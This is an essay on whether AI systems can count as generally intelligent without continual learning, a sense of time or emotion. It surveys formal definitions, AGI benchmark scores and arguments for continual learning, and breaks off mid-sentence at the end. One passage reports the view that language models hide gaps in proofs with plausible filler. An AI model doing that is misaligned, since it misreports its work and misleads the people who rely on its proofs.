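# Can AI Count as General Intelligence Without Continual Learning, a Sense of Time or Emotion?

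## What does it mean to call a machine generally intelligent?

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with this ability, and people usually judge it against human abilities. Definitions differ on whether general intelligence includes learning, which matters more now that AI systems prove theorems and complete long software tasks while seeming to lack things that nearly every person has. These systems mostly do not learn from being used. They do not register the passing of time unless their input indicates it. Researchers dispute whether anything in them functions as emotion.

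A case from the summer of 2026 shows the problem. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to settle the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which move each point of a space to another point by adding and multiplying its coordinates. It holds that such a map has a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant (roughly, how much the map stretches space around a point) is the same nonzero number everywhere (Gao, 2026, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*). Alpöge posted a three-dimensional map whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which sends three different points to the same place, so it can't have an inverse. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said the result had passed the proof checker Lean by the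 time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

A couple of days later, John D. Cook asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the counterexample was found. According to Cook's *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), Claude replied that the question had a false premise because "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found." Cook does not name the version of Claude. But Fable 5 itself, in a new session without web access or saved notes, would have had no record of the discovery either. Anthropic's engineers describe the general situation in a passage that VentureBeat quotes: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

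### Models, agents and successions of models

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how training sets these weights in two stages. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, such as wrongly predicting the next piece of a text. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During post-training, developers refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer.

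Once training stops, the model's weights stay frozen in ordinary use. Any information it uses about the task at hand has to fit into its context window, the text and other input that it can process at one time. Inside that window a model can adapt quite a lot. It can adopt a new notation or continue a pattern after seeing a few examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and its effects disappear with the window. For example, in a paper that extends Alpöge's counterexample to every dimension above two, Gao credits Fable 5 with help on the proofs. The model's training presumably ended before the counterexample was discovered, so the counterexample must have reached the model through the context window.

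An AI agent is a model plus the software that lets it act. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* lists the parts of one design: a harness, which calls the model repeatedly and passes its requests to tools; a sandbox, where the model can run code and edit files; and a session log, which stores everything that has happened. The log can grow far longer than the context window, so the harness has to select or summarise what the model reads. It is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. The model can also use external memory by writing notes to files and reading them in another session. A one-line note ("Jacobian conjecture: false in dimension three, see map") would have been enough to give Cook a correct answer.

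Developers also gather feedback, train the model further and release new versions, so a Claude trained on text from the autumn of 2026 will probably have the counterexample in its weights. Someone who says that Claude does not learn could therefore mean the frozen model, the deployed agent with its notes, or the succession of retrained versions. The claim is true of the frozen model, at best half true of an agent that keeps good notes, and false of the succession, although the company's staff decide what each new version learns and when.

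Anthropic gives a small example of how a model, the agent built on it and the succession of models can differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up, so engineers had the harness reset the context. When they put Claude Opus 4.5 into the same harness, the habit was gone and the resets were useless. The flaw belonged to Sonnet 4.5, but the agent built on it had a workaround, and a later model didn't need one. Cook would draw the boundary elsewhere. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook denies that Claude solved anything and compares it to a piece of chalk in a mathematician's hand.

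### Intelligence as performance over many tasks

The best-known formal definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They went through definitions by psychologists and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent: a rule that takes the whole history of an interaction and gives a probability for each possible next action.
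- $\mu$ is an environment: a rule that takes the same history and gives probabilities for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. Chess is an environment, with a reward for winning.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
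- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment counts for about a thousandth and a 20-bit one for about a millionth.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A system scores high on this measure mainly by being useful in many environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a trivial program that keeps a table of which action tends to work after each observation, because the table is of some use almost everywhere and Deep Blue is useful in only one rather complex environment. For the same reason, proving a single famous theorem adds almost nothing to a model's score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, since $K$ is not computable. The weights also rest on Occam's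 razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects as a basis for defining intelligence.

Legg and Hutter stress learning because an agent cannot fully anticipate so many environments and has to adapt to them. But the agent in their formula is a fixed rule. Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, never changes. It learns only in the sense that its history is one of its inputs. Frozen weights are therefore no obstacle on this definition, but losing its history lowers a system's score. One of the paper's toy environments gives a reward whenever an action differs from the one before it, and an agent that cannot remember its previous action will miss the pattern. A model that starts every session blank will likewise miss any pattern that runs across sessions.

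How much this lowers Fable 5's score depends on what counts as an environment. If each session is a separate environment, the model loses nothing by having no record of 19 July. If all its sessions form one long interaction, it loses whatever depended on carrying results forward, though notes can recover part of that. In either case, the gap can lower the score but does not disqualify the system. Legg and Hutter even accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough.

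### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) thinks that measuring skill is the wrong approach, because engineers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, since nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general ability to learn it, but a machine may have acquired the skill in another way. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the test differs from the practice. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses the core idea as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire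 them.

Chollet measures the distance between practice and test with a second ratio, which he calls generalization difficulty:

$$GD = \frac{H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{TrainSol})}{H(\text{Sol})}$$

Here $H(\text{Sol})$ is the length of the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The numerator is the length of the code still needed when starting from the shortest program that did best during practice. A value of 0 means that program already works on the test, and a value near 1 means practice hardly helped.

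Chollet's formal scheme separates the "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is a training algorithm for games, and the skill program is the network it produces, a frozen version of what the system can do. Read literally, this makes Fable 5 a skill program. The counterexample would then be evidence of the model's skill, and the intelligence would belong to the training process, perhaps together with the people who run it. Some mathematicians reacted similarly. Smithsonian's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thinks the result mostly shows there are "a lot of polynomials", too many for people to check unaided.

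The literal reading seems too hasty, though. Chollet lets a skill program have a working memory and some ability to adapt within its task, and describes the split between training and evaluation as a conceptual device. A language model that works out an unfamiliar puzzle from three examples in its context window has acquired a skill from very little practice. The skill doesn't have to last, either. In the basic version of Chollet's scheme, the system starts every new task blank, and lifelong learning is only a possible extension. So this definition makes learning essential, but not obviously *continual* learning. A model could learn efficiently within each session without getting better from one month to the next.

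Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition, and others doubt that it covers everything people mean by "intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more than that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance-based definitions may be so loose that existing systems trivially meet them, while Chollet's may end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, the kind in his ARC benchmark.

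### Intelligence as the human range

Public arguments about AGI mostly compare machines with people. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* collects several versions of this comparison. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale from "emerging" to "superhuman" that grades systems by what they can do, regardless of how they do it. The tasks it covers explicitly include learning new skills.

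The short essay *Broadly human level, cognitively complete AGI* distinguishes three ideas that these definitions tend to conflate: being general (handling many kinds of problem), being broadly human level, and being cognitively complete (having all the human faculties in roughly human proportion). The essay counts language models as general but not as broadly human level or cognitively complete. Its judgment about human level is out of date, at least for mathematics. The opening case casts doubt on completeness. If a human mathematician settled a famous conjecture and days later had no idea that anyone had done so, their colleagues would worry, and further theorems would not reassure them. Under OpenAI's definition, the same lapse matters only as far as the job requires memory.

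Some researchers now score AI systems ability by ability, much as psychologists test people. The weak point of any comparison with humans is the choice of which abilities to count. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling with them. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, in people or machines, because abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term. If Gopnik is right, a model that is good at mathematical proofs but poor at lasting learning has an unusual mix of abilities, and there may be no good answer to whether that mix is "general".

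### The three gaps, and two kinds of requirement

Continual learning means making lasting improvements from experience during use without losing earlier abilities. The session of 19 July produced no such improvement in Fable 5's weights.

A sense of time is awareness of how much time has passed and of where one stands between past and future, which is different from knowing facts about dates. Claude's answer to Cook suggests a gap here too, since it presented the state of mathematics at the end of training as current. Someone back from six months at sea would expect to have missed some news. The reply did go on to ask Cook for a source.

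Emotion is harder to define. An emotion-like state is an internal state that has some of the effects of an emotion, such as shifting priorities, whether or not anything feels it. Roytburg reports Buzzard's view that language models tend to hide gaps in a proof with plausible filler, and that a model, unlike a human colleague, has no reputation to lose by being wrong. Fear of embarrassment discourages human mathematicians from hiding such gaps, and it is an open question whether something else in a model could have the same effect.

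The phrase "whether or not anything feels it" matters because intelligence, consciousness and moral status are different questions. Consciousness concerns whether a system has any experience, and moral status whether its interests count for their own sake. Most people think a dog's suffering matters regardless of how intelligent the dog is. Legg and Hutter set consciousness and emotion aside except where they make a measurable difference to performance, and they allow that emotion might. A model could score highly on any of the definitions above without feeling anything, so a demonstration that current models feel nothing would not show that they lack intelligence.

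The claim that intelligence requires continual learning, a sense of time or emotion can mean two things. The ability could be a constitutive requirement, meaning that a system without it would by definition not be intelligent, however well it performed. Or it could be an enabling requirement, meaning that a system needs it in practice to reach or keep a level of performance, though a substitute might exist. A marathon has both kinds of requirement. Covering the distance on foot is constitutive, so a person who takes the bus has not run a marathon, even if they reach the finish first. Shoes are an enabling requirement because nearly every runner needs them in practice, but Abebe Bikila won the 1960 Olympic marathon barefoot.

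Legg and Hutter define intelligence by what a system's capacities achieve, whatever those capacities are, so continual learning, a sense of time and emotion could only be enabling requirements. For Chollet, acquiring skill is constitutive of intelligence, though how long the skill must last is open to argument. If the standard is human ability, every ability on the list is constitutive of matching humans, which is a weaker claim than saying it is constitutive of intelligence. Enabling and constitutive claims also need different support. Evidence that people decide badly without emotion would show that emotion is an enabling requirement in people. Extending that claim to machines would require showing that no substitute works, and calling emotion constitutive would require an argument about what intelligence is.

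## Can a system be generally intelligent if a human ability is missing?

No person has every human ability, so a standard for AGI based on people must allow some gaps. Researchers disagree about which ones. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that AI systems are already generally intelligent and that the human traits they lack are not essential. Four months earlier, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues had scored OpenAI's GPT-5 a little over halfway to AGI in *A Definition of AGI*, with zero for lasting memory. The two groups disagree more about how a missing ability affects whether a system counts as generally intelligent than about what the models could do.

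### The case that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) start from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In a passage quoted by *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, they say we infer that other people understand things from how they behave, talk and solve problems, not by looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but several together can be good evidence. They want to judge machines the same way. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

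According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think that leading models had reached the expert tier by early 2026. Very few people reach the superhuman tier, so it can't be a condition of general intelligence. The Jacobian counterexample came five months later and, if anything, strengthens this part of their case.

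Chen and colleagues spend most of the commentary answering objections, three of which bear on missing abilities. They concede that language models do not form their own goals, and that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task, but argue that intelligence does not require autonomy. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately, but only when asked. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. To the objection that models need far more data than children do, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one.

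The chess reply is reasonable within its scope, though Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, would say it assumes what it needs to prove. It addresses how much experience a learner needs to reach a given level, but not whether the learner can keep learning afterwards. A chess master who learned slowly can still learn from their next game, whereas a frozen model is more like a master who lost the ability to learn new openings on the day they earned the title. That player would do well at first but lose ground over the years as opponents prepared for them.

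### What good answers are evidence of

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, raises an old objection to judging intelligence by output. A big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible conversation, could pass any typed test, and Maudlin thinks no one would call the table intelligent, although Legg and Hutter would. The table also shows why the Oracle is a poor guide to whether intelligence needs agency. Both give good answers when asked, and neither description specifies what happens inside, so whether someone calls the Oracle intelligent depends on whether they imagine a mind or a table inside it. Will Conner, another commenter, objects more directly. Conner finds it at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them, and sees nothing in the Oracle comparison that counts against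 this.

Maudlin thinks behaviour supports a claim of intelligence only through an inference to the best explanation, which must consider everything known about where the behaviour came from. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but can no longer tell this at a glance after learning that people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, clever conversation could justify inferring that a person is intelligent without justifying the same inference about a computer that produced the same words.

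A look-up table is not a serious explanation of current models, because it could not have produced the Jacobian counterexample unless someone had already known the answer and stored it. But Maudlin is right that the source of the behaviour matters, and it matters most for abilities that nobody has tested. Chen and colleagues rightly point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for the models. We have good reason to do so, because human abilities tend to occur together. Anyone who wins a medal at a mathematics olympiad will almost certainly remember the event the next day, but the same result from a model is no evidence that it will remember anything. Reasoning tests strongly predict how people do on other cognitive tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume that this correlation holds for AI, so they give reasoning no extra weight in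 their scoring.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, takes the asymmetry further. People built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of predictions about text. Vannacci holds that this mechanism explains the models' behaviour well enough without adding intelligence. The same argument would seem to rule out human intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons. But people would still be intelligent, because a description of how a system works and a description of it as intelligent can both be true. Researchers also understand the mechanism less well than the argument requires. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

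### Are the missing abilities inessential, or just inconvenient?

Daniel Story makes the most relevant objection in a comment on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, but they call it anthropocentric when critics require human abilities that models lack, such as controlling a body. Story objects that the definition was anthropocentric from the start. Story grants that a disembodied alien might be intelligent, but on this definition it would not have AGI if it lacked core human abilities. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* makes the related argument that claims to have reached AGI depend on changing what the term has historically meant.

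Chen and colleagues have a partial defence. Their definition asks for *almost* all cognitive tasks, which allows a few gaps, and moving one's limbs is arguably not a cognitive task. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out motor skills, because they want to measure the mind and not its actuators. Neither defence works as well for lasting learning. Remembering on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday is plainly cognitive, and many other tasks depend on it, such as supervising a student or treating a patient over several months. A system that can't do it lacks part of what nearly every job longer than a session requires, unless notes or some other substitute make up for it.

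Chen and colleagues say it would be unfair to expect one system to match number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, since no human masters both fields. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) replies that no human has a model's memory, data or energy supply either, and that a person with those resources might do at least as well. The commenter suggests comparing machines and people given equal energy and space, and likens the present comparison to firing a projectile from a cannon and announcing that we have achieved flight. This is a fair point about efficiency, but it doesn't show that models fail at the tasks, which is what matters under a task-based definition.

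Another commenter there asks what exactly is supposed to be intelligent, and sees no natural boundary between two versions of GPT, or between one user's conversation and the next. This matters when the missing ability is memory, because a frozen model, an agent with saved notes and a succession of retrained models lack it to very different degrees. Chen and colleagues' conclusion could therefore hold for only some of these systems.

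The blog post *Turing cycles* argues that the question itself is faulty because human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", which AI has in one sense and lacks in another. If so, the natural next step is to list those abilities.

### A profile of ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult." They test for ten abilities, adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of test results. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score. The table restates their results with each ability scored out of 100.

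| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 20 | 40 |
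| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge without making things up | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | | **27** | **57** |

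Both models scored zero on the storage questions, which are ordinary requests. A user might ask for a summary of the novel draft they shared yesterday, or for a balance sheet laid out to the standard discussed earlier in the week.

These figures are out of date, since Hendrycks and colleagues' project page gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to close every gap except lasting memory, which they thought would take a breakthrough. Khoja, who co-authored the definition, gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Memory storage is worth ten points, so a model would need more than five of them to score above 95%.

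A system loses points for only one of the three gaps, the lack of continual learning. The list includes no test of whether a system is aware of elapsed time or has emotion-like states. It does cover reaction speed, musical rhythm, remembering when an event happened, and general knowledge about time, such as whether it takes longer to make a sandwich or to bake bread. The abilities related to emotion are recognising it in a face or voice and simulating it when reading a sentence aloud. A system with a decent clock, good records and no emotion-like states could probably get full marks.

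The absence of a sense of time from CHC theory may reflect how intelligence is tested rather than what intelligence requires. The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of test scores that rise and fall together from person to person. The method can only find abilities that the tests measure and that people differ in. Nearly everyone who takes an intelligence test can tell whether they have been there for ten minutes or three hours, so test designers had little reason to ask. Tests built this way could easily miss an ability that all human test-takers have but machines lack.

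### Are workarounds cheating?

Developers compensate for the lack of storage by putting everything relevant into a long context window, and for unreliable recall by having the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", where a system uses its strengths in some areas to make up for profound weaknesses in others. They disable external tools in tests such as arithmetic and working memory for text, and they do not regard searching a database as a substitute for an integrated memory of one's own experience. They suggest that real storage might be an added module that keeps adjusting the weights as the system gains experience.

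The two complaints about these workarounds need different support. The first is that they perform badly, because long contexts take a lot of computation, overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. On this view, storage is an enabling requirement with a poor substitute that could improve. The second is that workarounds create an "illusion" of generality, which suggests that they would not count however well they worked. This is closer to a constitutive claim, and its main support is the decision to define AGI by the separate abilities that people have.

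It is also hard to say which workarounds should count. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before answering, and a critic could say this uses the model's strength in language to compensate for weak reasoning. That would not matter to Chen and colleagues, who deny that intelligence has to work as it does in humans. Whether an agent's saved notes amount to memory depends partly on how well they serve the functions of memory, which is an empirical question.

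### How the rule for combining scores decides the result

A system's overall score also depends on how much weight each ability gets. Hendrycks and colleagues take a simple average, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would be "functionally impaired" by a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

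A simple average treats intelligence like a decathlon. An athlete who fails to clear any height in the pole vault scores zero for that event but keeps the points from the other nine. In a relay, by contrast, a team with a missing runner doesn't finish, however fast the others are. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks general intelligence is more like the relay, and uses a family of averages that runs from one extreme to the other:

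$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of abilities, $s_i$ is the score on each one as a fraction of full marks, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. At $p = -1$ it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak scores even more, and as $p$ falls without limit only the lowest score counts.

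GPT-5's ten scores add up to 570, so their ordinary average is 57. Their strict geometric mean is 0 because the storage score is 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing a zero with one millionth. The other nine scores, written as fractions, multiply to about 0.00726. Multiplying that by one millionth and taking the tenth root gives 0.153, or about 15%. (Fourati reports 16, from slightly different scores.) The next table shows what happens if GPT-5's storage score improves and nothing else changes.

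| Storage score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (with the floor) | 57.0 | 15.3 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 57.1 | 38.6 | 8.5 |
| 30 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 49.1 |

If a model's memory score rose from 0 to 1 out of 100, its overall score would rise by 23 points under the geometric mean but by only a tenth of a point under the ordinary average. The next 29 marks for memory would add only about 16 more points to the geometric mean. A 23-point gain seems too large for a system that can retain only a single grocery list, though a tenth of a point seems almost as unreasonable, because it treats the arrival of lasting memory as negligible.

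The result also depends heavily on the floor and on how the abilities are divided. If the floor were one ten-thousandth rather than one millionth, the same model's geometric mean would be 24 instead of 15. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that CHC theory has a broad factor that covers both storing and retrieving long-term memories. If we merge the two and give GPT-5 the average of its scores, 0 and 40, no zero is left, and the geometric mean of the nine remaining abilities is 54. Splitting abilities more finely has the opposite effect. GPT-5 scored 70 for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one small part of it, a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning. According to Fourati, the weighted geometric mean of the parts of on-the-spot reasoning is 19.

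Fourati's headline figure averages the results for every $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. To support it, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different quantities and can be close by chance.

The better argument for a strict rule is that abilities depend on each other, so a serious weakness in one limits the others. This is often true of people, and a child who could store nothing new would never learn calculus. But GPT-5 has full marks for mathematics and none for storage, because training gave it what a person would have had to learn and remember. Its lack of storage doesn't limit it in school and university mathematics, at least, though it may well do so in a research project that runs for months. The right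 rule therefore depends on what the system has to do. Strong abilities can make up for a weak one on exam questions that arrive one at a time, but a serious weakness can make a long project fail if the project draws on every ability at once. Neither the ten scores nor any other set of test results determines which kind of task general intelligence resembles.

A stricter average also cannot penalise a gap that nobody measures. Fourati applied the method to 17 other benchmarks, with newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro, and lists continual learning and memory formation among the areas that benchmarks still need to cover better.

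### Abilities that hold each other up

Reynolds offers a reason to treat some gaps as worse than others. On this account, general intelligence is a homeostatic property cluster, a concept philosophers of science apply to biological species. Tigers share stripes, teeth and habits because breeding keeps these features together. The boundaries are fuzzy, and a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Similarly, intelligence would be a set of abilities plus whatever keeps them together under stress. For example, when tiredness weakens a person's working memory, they can rely more on what they know and pay attention more selectively.

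Reynolds proposes weighting abilities by how central they are, but the illustrative weights do not do much to penalise a lack of memory. Storage gets 7% where Hendrycks and colleagues gave it 10%, and GPT-5's total rises to about 64. The penalty comes from a separate index of stability, which combines three measurements:

- whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a change in testing conditions, such as a delay or the loss of a tool
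- whether the system still knows what testers taught it after one, three and seven days, in new sessions without tools
- whether its errors decrease over repeated attempts with feedback.

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and the index is their geometric mean, again with a floor of one millionth on each score. A system with 0.9 for the pattern, 0.9 for correcting errors and 0 for retention would have an index of about 0.01.

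Reynolds also tries to separate contortion from legitimate compensation by testing a system with its tools intact, then degraded, then removed. To use invented figures, if retrieval falls from 80% to 70% to 65%, the tool was helping an ability that the system already had. If it falls from 80% to 45% to 20%, the tool was substituting for a missing ability. This test is more useful than a blanket ban on tools, but it requires first deciding what is part of the system and what is a tool. An agent would fail badly if its files were deleted, but so would a person who lost the brain structures that store memories, and no one would conclude that the person's memory had been a contortion. Reynolds counts only a single instance of a model as the system, so the agent's files are tools.

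The cluster account fits awkwardly with Reynolds's conclusion that a system unable to retain anything is "missing something constitutive." A system can belong to a cluster without having every ability in it, and Reynolds says that belonging is a matter of degree and that stabilising mechanisms can partly replace each other. The absence of lasting learning would disqualify a system only if lasting learning held the other abilities together.

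People's abilities largely depend on continual learning, since they acquire most of their skills that way and lose them without practice. A frozen model keeps its abilities without further learning. Reynolds imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% tomorrow, in a new session. If both tests start from a blank session and are equally hard, that shouldn't happen to a frozen model, because nothing in it has changed overnight. Its abilities are in this respect more stable than a person's. But the model becomes outdated as the world changes, as when Claude told Cook that nobody had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. How much that matters depends on how long the system has to work before someone retrains it.

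## Does an intelligence have to keep learning?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks the phrase "continual learning" is redundant. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, Sutton says that people and animals always learn while they act, and finds it weird that anyone expects doctoral-level expertise from a system whose weights never change. Sutton also calls learning a central part of the mind. On this view, a frozen model lacks that part, which is a worse problem than going out of date.

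People give three main arguments that an intelligence has to keep learning. One starts from the definition of intelligence, one from the size of the world, and one from what makes people useful at work. They often appear together but support different conclusions.

### The argument from definition

1. Intelligence is the acquiring of new skills.
2. A model with frozen weights no longer acquires new skills.
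3. So a frozen model is not intelligent. It only displays what an intelligent process learned earlier.

The first premise is close to Chollet's definition. Patel (2026) mentions a similar definition in *The sample efficiency black hole*, in which a system is more intelligent the less data it needs to work competently in a field. This fits ordinary usage fairly well. If two people become equally good at a card game, but one needed a single round to learn it and the other fifty, most of us would call the first brighter.

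The second premise is harder to defend, because models do pick up skills inside the context window. Sutton replies that the weights stay the same. In the same interview, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and now business partner, argues that new context changes the model's state, but the model learned how to respond to different states during training, so it isn't learning anything when it responds to the new one.

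That reply defends the second premise by changing the first. It redefines intelligence as acquiring skills *by changing weights*, and it is not obvious why a definition of intelligence should specify the mechanism. People with a medical condition called transient global amnesia store almost no new memories for several hours and then recover. They ask the same questions over and over, but they can hold a conversation and do familiar tasks. Their families worry about their memory but don't conclude that they have temporarily stopped being intelligent.

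A definition could still require a skill to last for a month or a year, but that requirement would need a justification. The usual reasons are practical and concern what happens to a system that doesn't retain what it learns.

### The big world argument

Sutton and Javed give one such reason, which they call the big world hypothesis. In outline:

1. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents.
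2. So any agent's model of the world is a severe approximation.
3. An approximation works best when it fits the part of the world that the agent is in at the moment.
4. Agents keep arriving in new parts of the world.
5. So an agent that stops adjusting its approximation will do badly.

The argument does not depend on the world changing. Sutton, Koop and Silver made this point in 2007, in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, and a small made-up example shows how it works. Suppose a weather forecaster can store only one number, the chance of rain tomorrow. It rains on 90% of days in the wet season and 10% of days in the dry season, the seasons are equally long, and every year is the same. The penalty for each forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. The best number to keep all year is 0.5, and its penalty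 is 0.25 every day. A forecaster who keeps revising the number can hold it near 0.9 in the wet season and near 0.1 in the dry season. The average penalty is then about

$$0.9 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 0.1 \times (0-0.9)^2 = 0.09$$

plus a little extra while the number catches up with each change of season. Continual learning cuts the penalty by almost two thirds, although nothing about the climate has changed.

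But a forecaster with room for *two* numbers and a calendar also gets 0.09, without learning anything. This is central to the disagreement about language models, because a large model stores a huge number of patterns and its context window, like the calendar, indicates which one applies. Continual learning helps only where the world has more "seasons" than the model can store, or where nothing in the context indicates the current season.

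Sutton and Javed think this will always be the case for most of what matters. They argue that no dataset covers what a particular person is thinking today or how a particular robot's motors have worn down. Javed also mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. It is hard to see how anyone could have prepared them for this, and the same will be true of many situations a machine could end up in.

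These are good examples, but they support only the conclusion that an agent that keeps learning has a better-fitting approximation, not that a fixed one must fail. By the argument's own second premise, the learning agent's approximation is severe too, and how much better it fits depends on the field. Sutton says that in mathematics and board games we already know how each move changes the situation, so a system can plan ahead without having to learn this. That may be part of why frozen models do so well in mathematics. Their knowledge also goes out of date less there than it would in running a shop, because theorems stay true while suppliers' prices change.

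A company can also keep a model up to date by retraining it every few months. Javed has two objections to relying on this. If all the engineers went on holiday, nobody would decide what the model should learn next. And a user who wants to teach the model something specific to their own work doesn't want to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what goes into the shared version. Javed is right that the series of models doesn't learn by itself, but that doesn't make the latest model perform any worse. The second objection is more serious, because retraining on pooled data will mostly miss what only one user needs.

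### The argument from work

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a living, starts from that last problem. Patel set out the argument in June 2025, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025):

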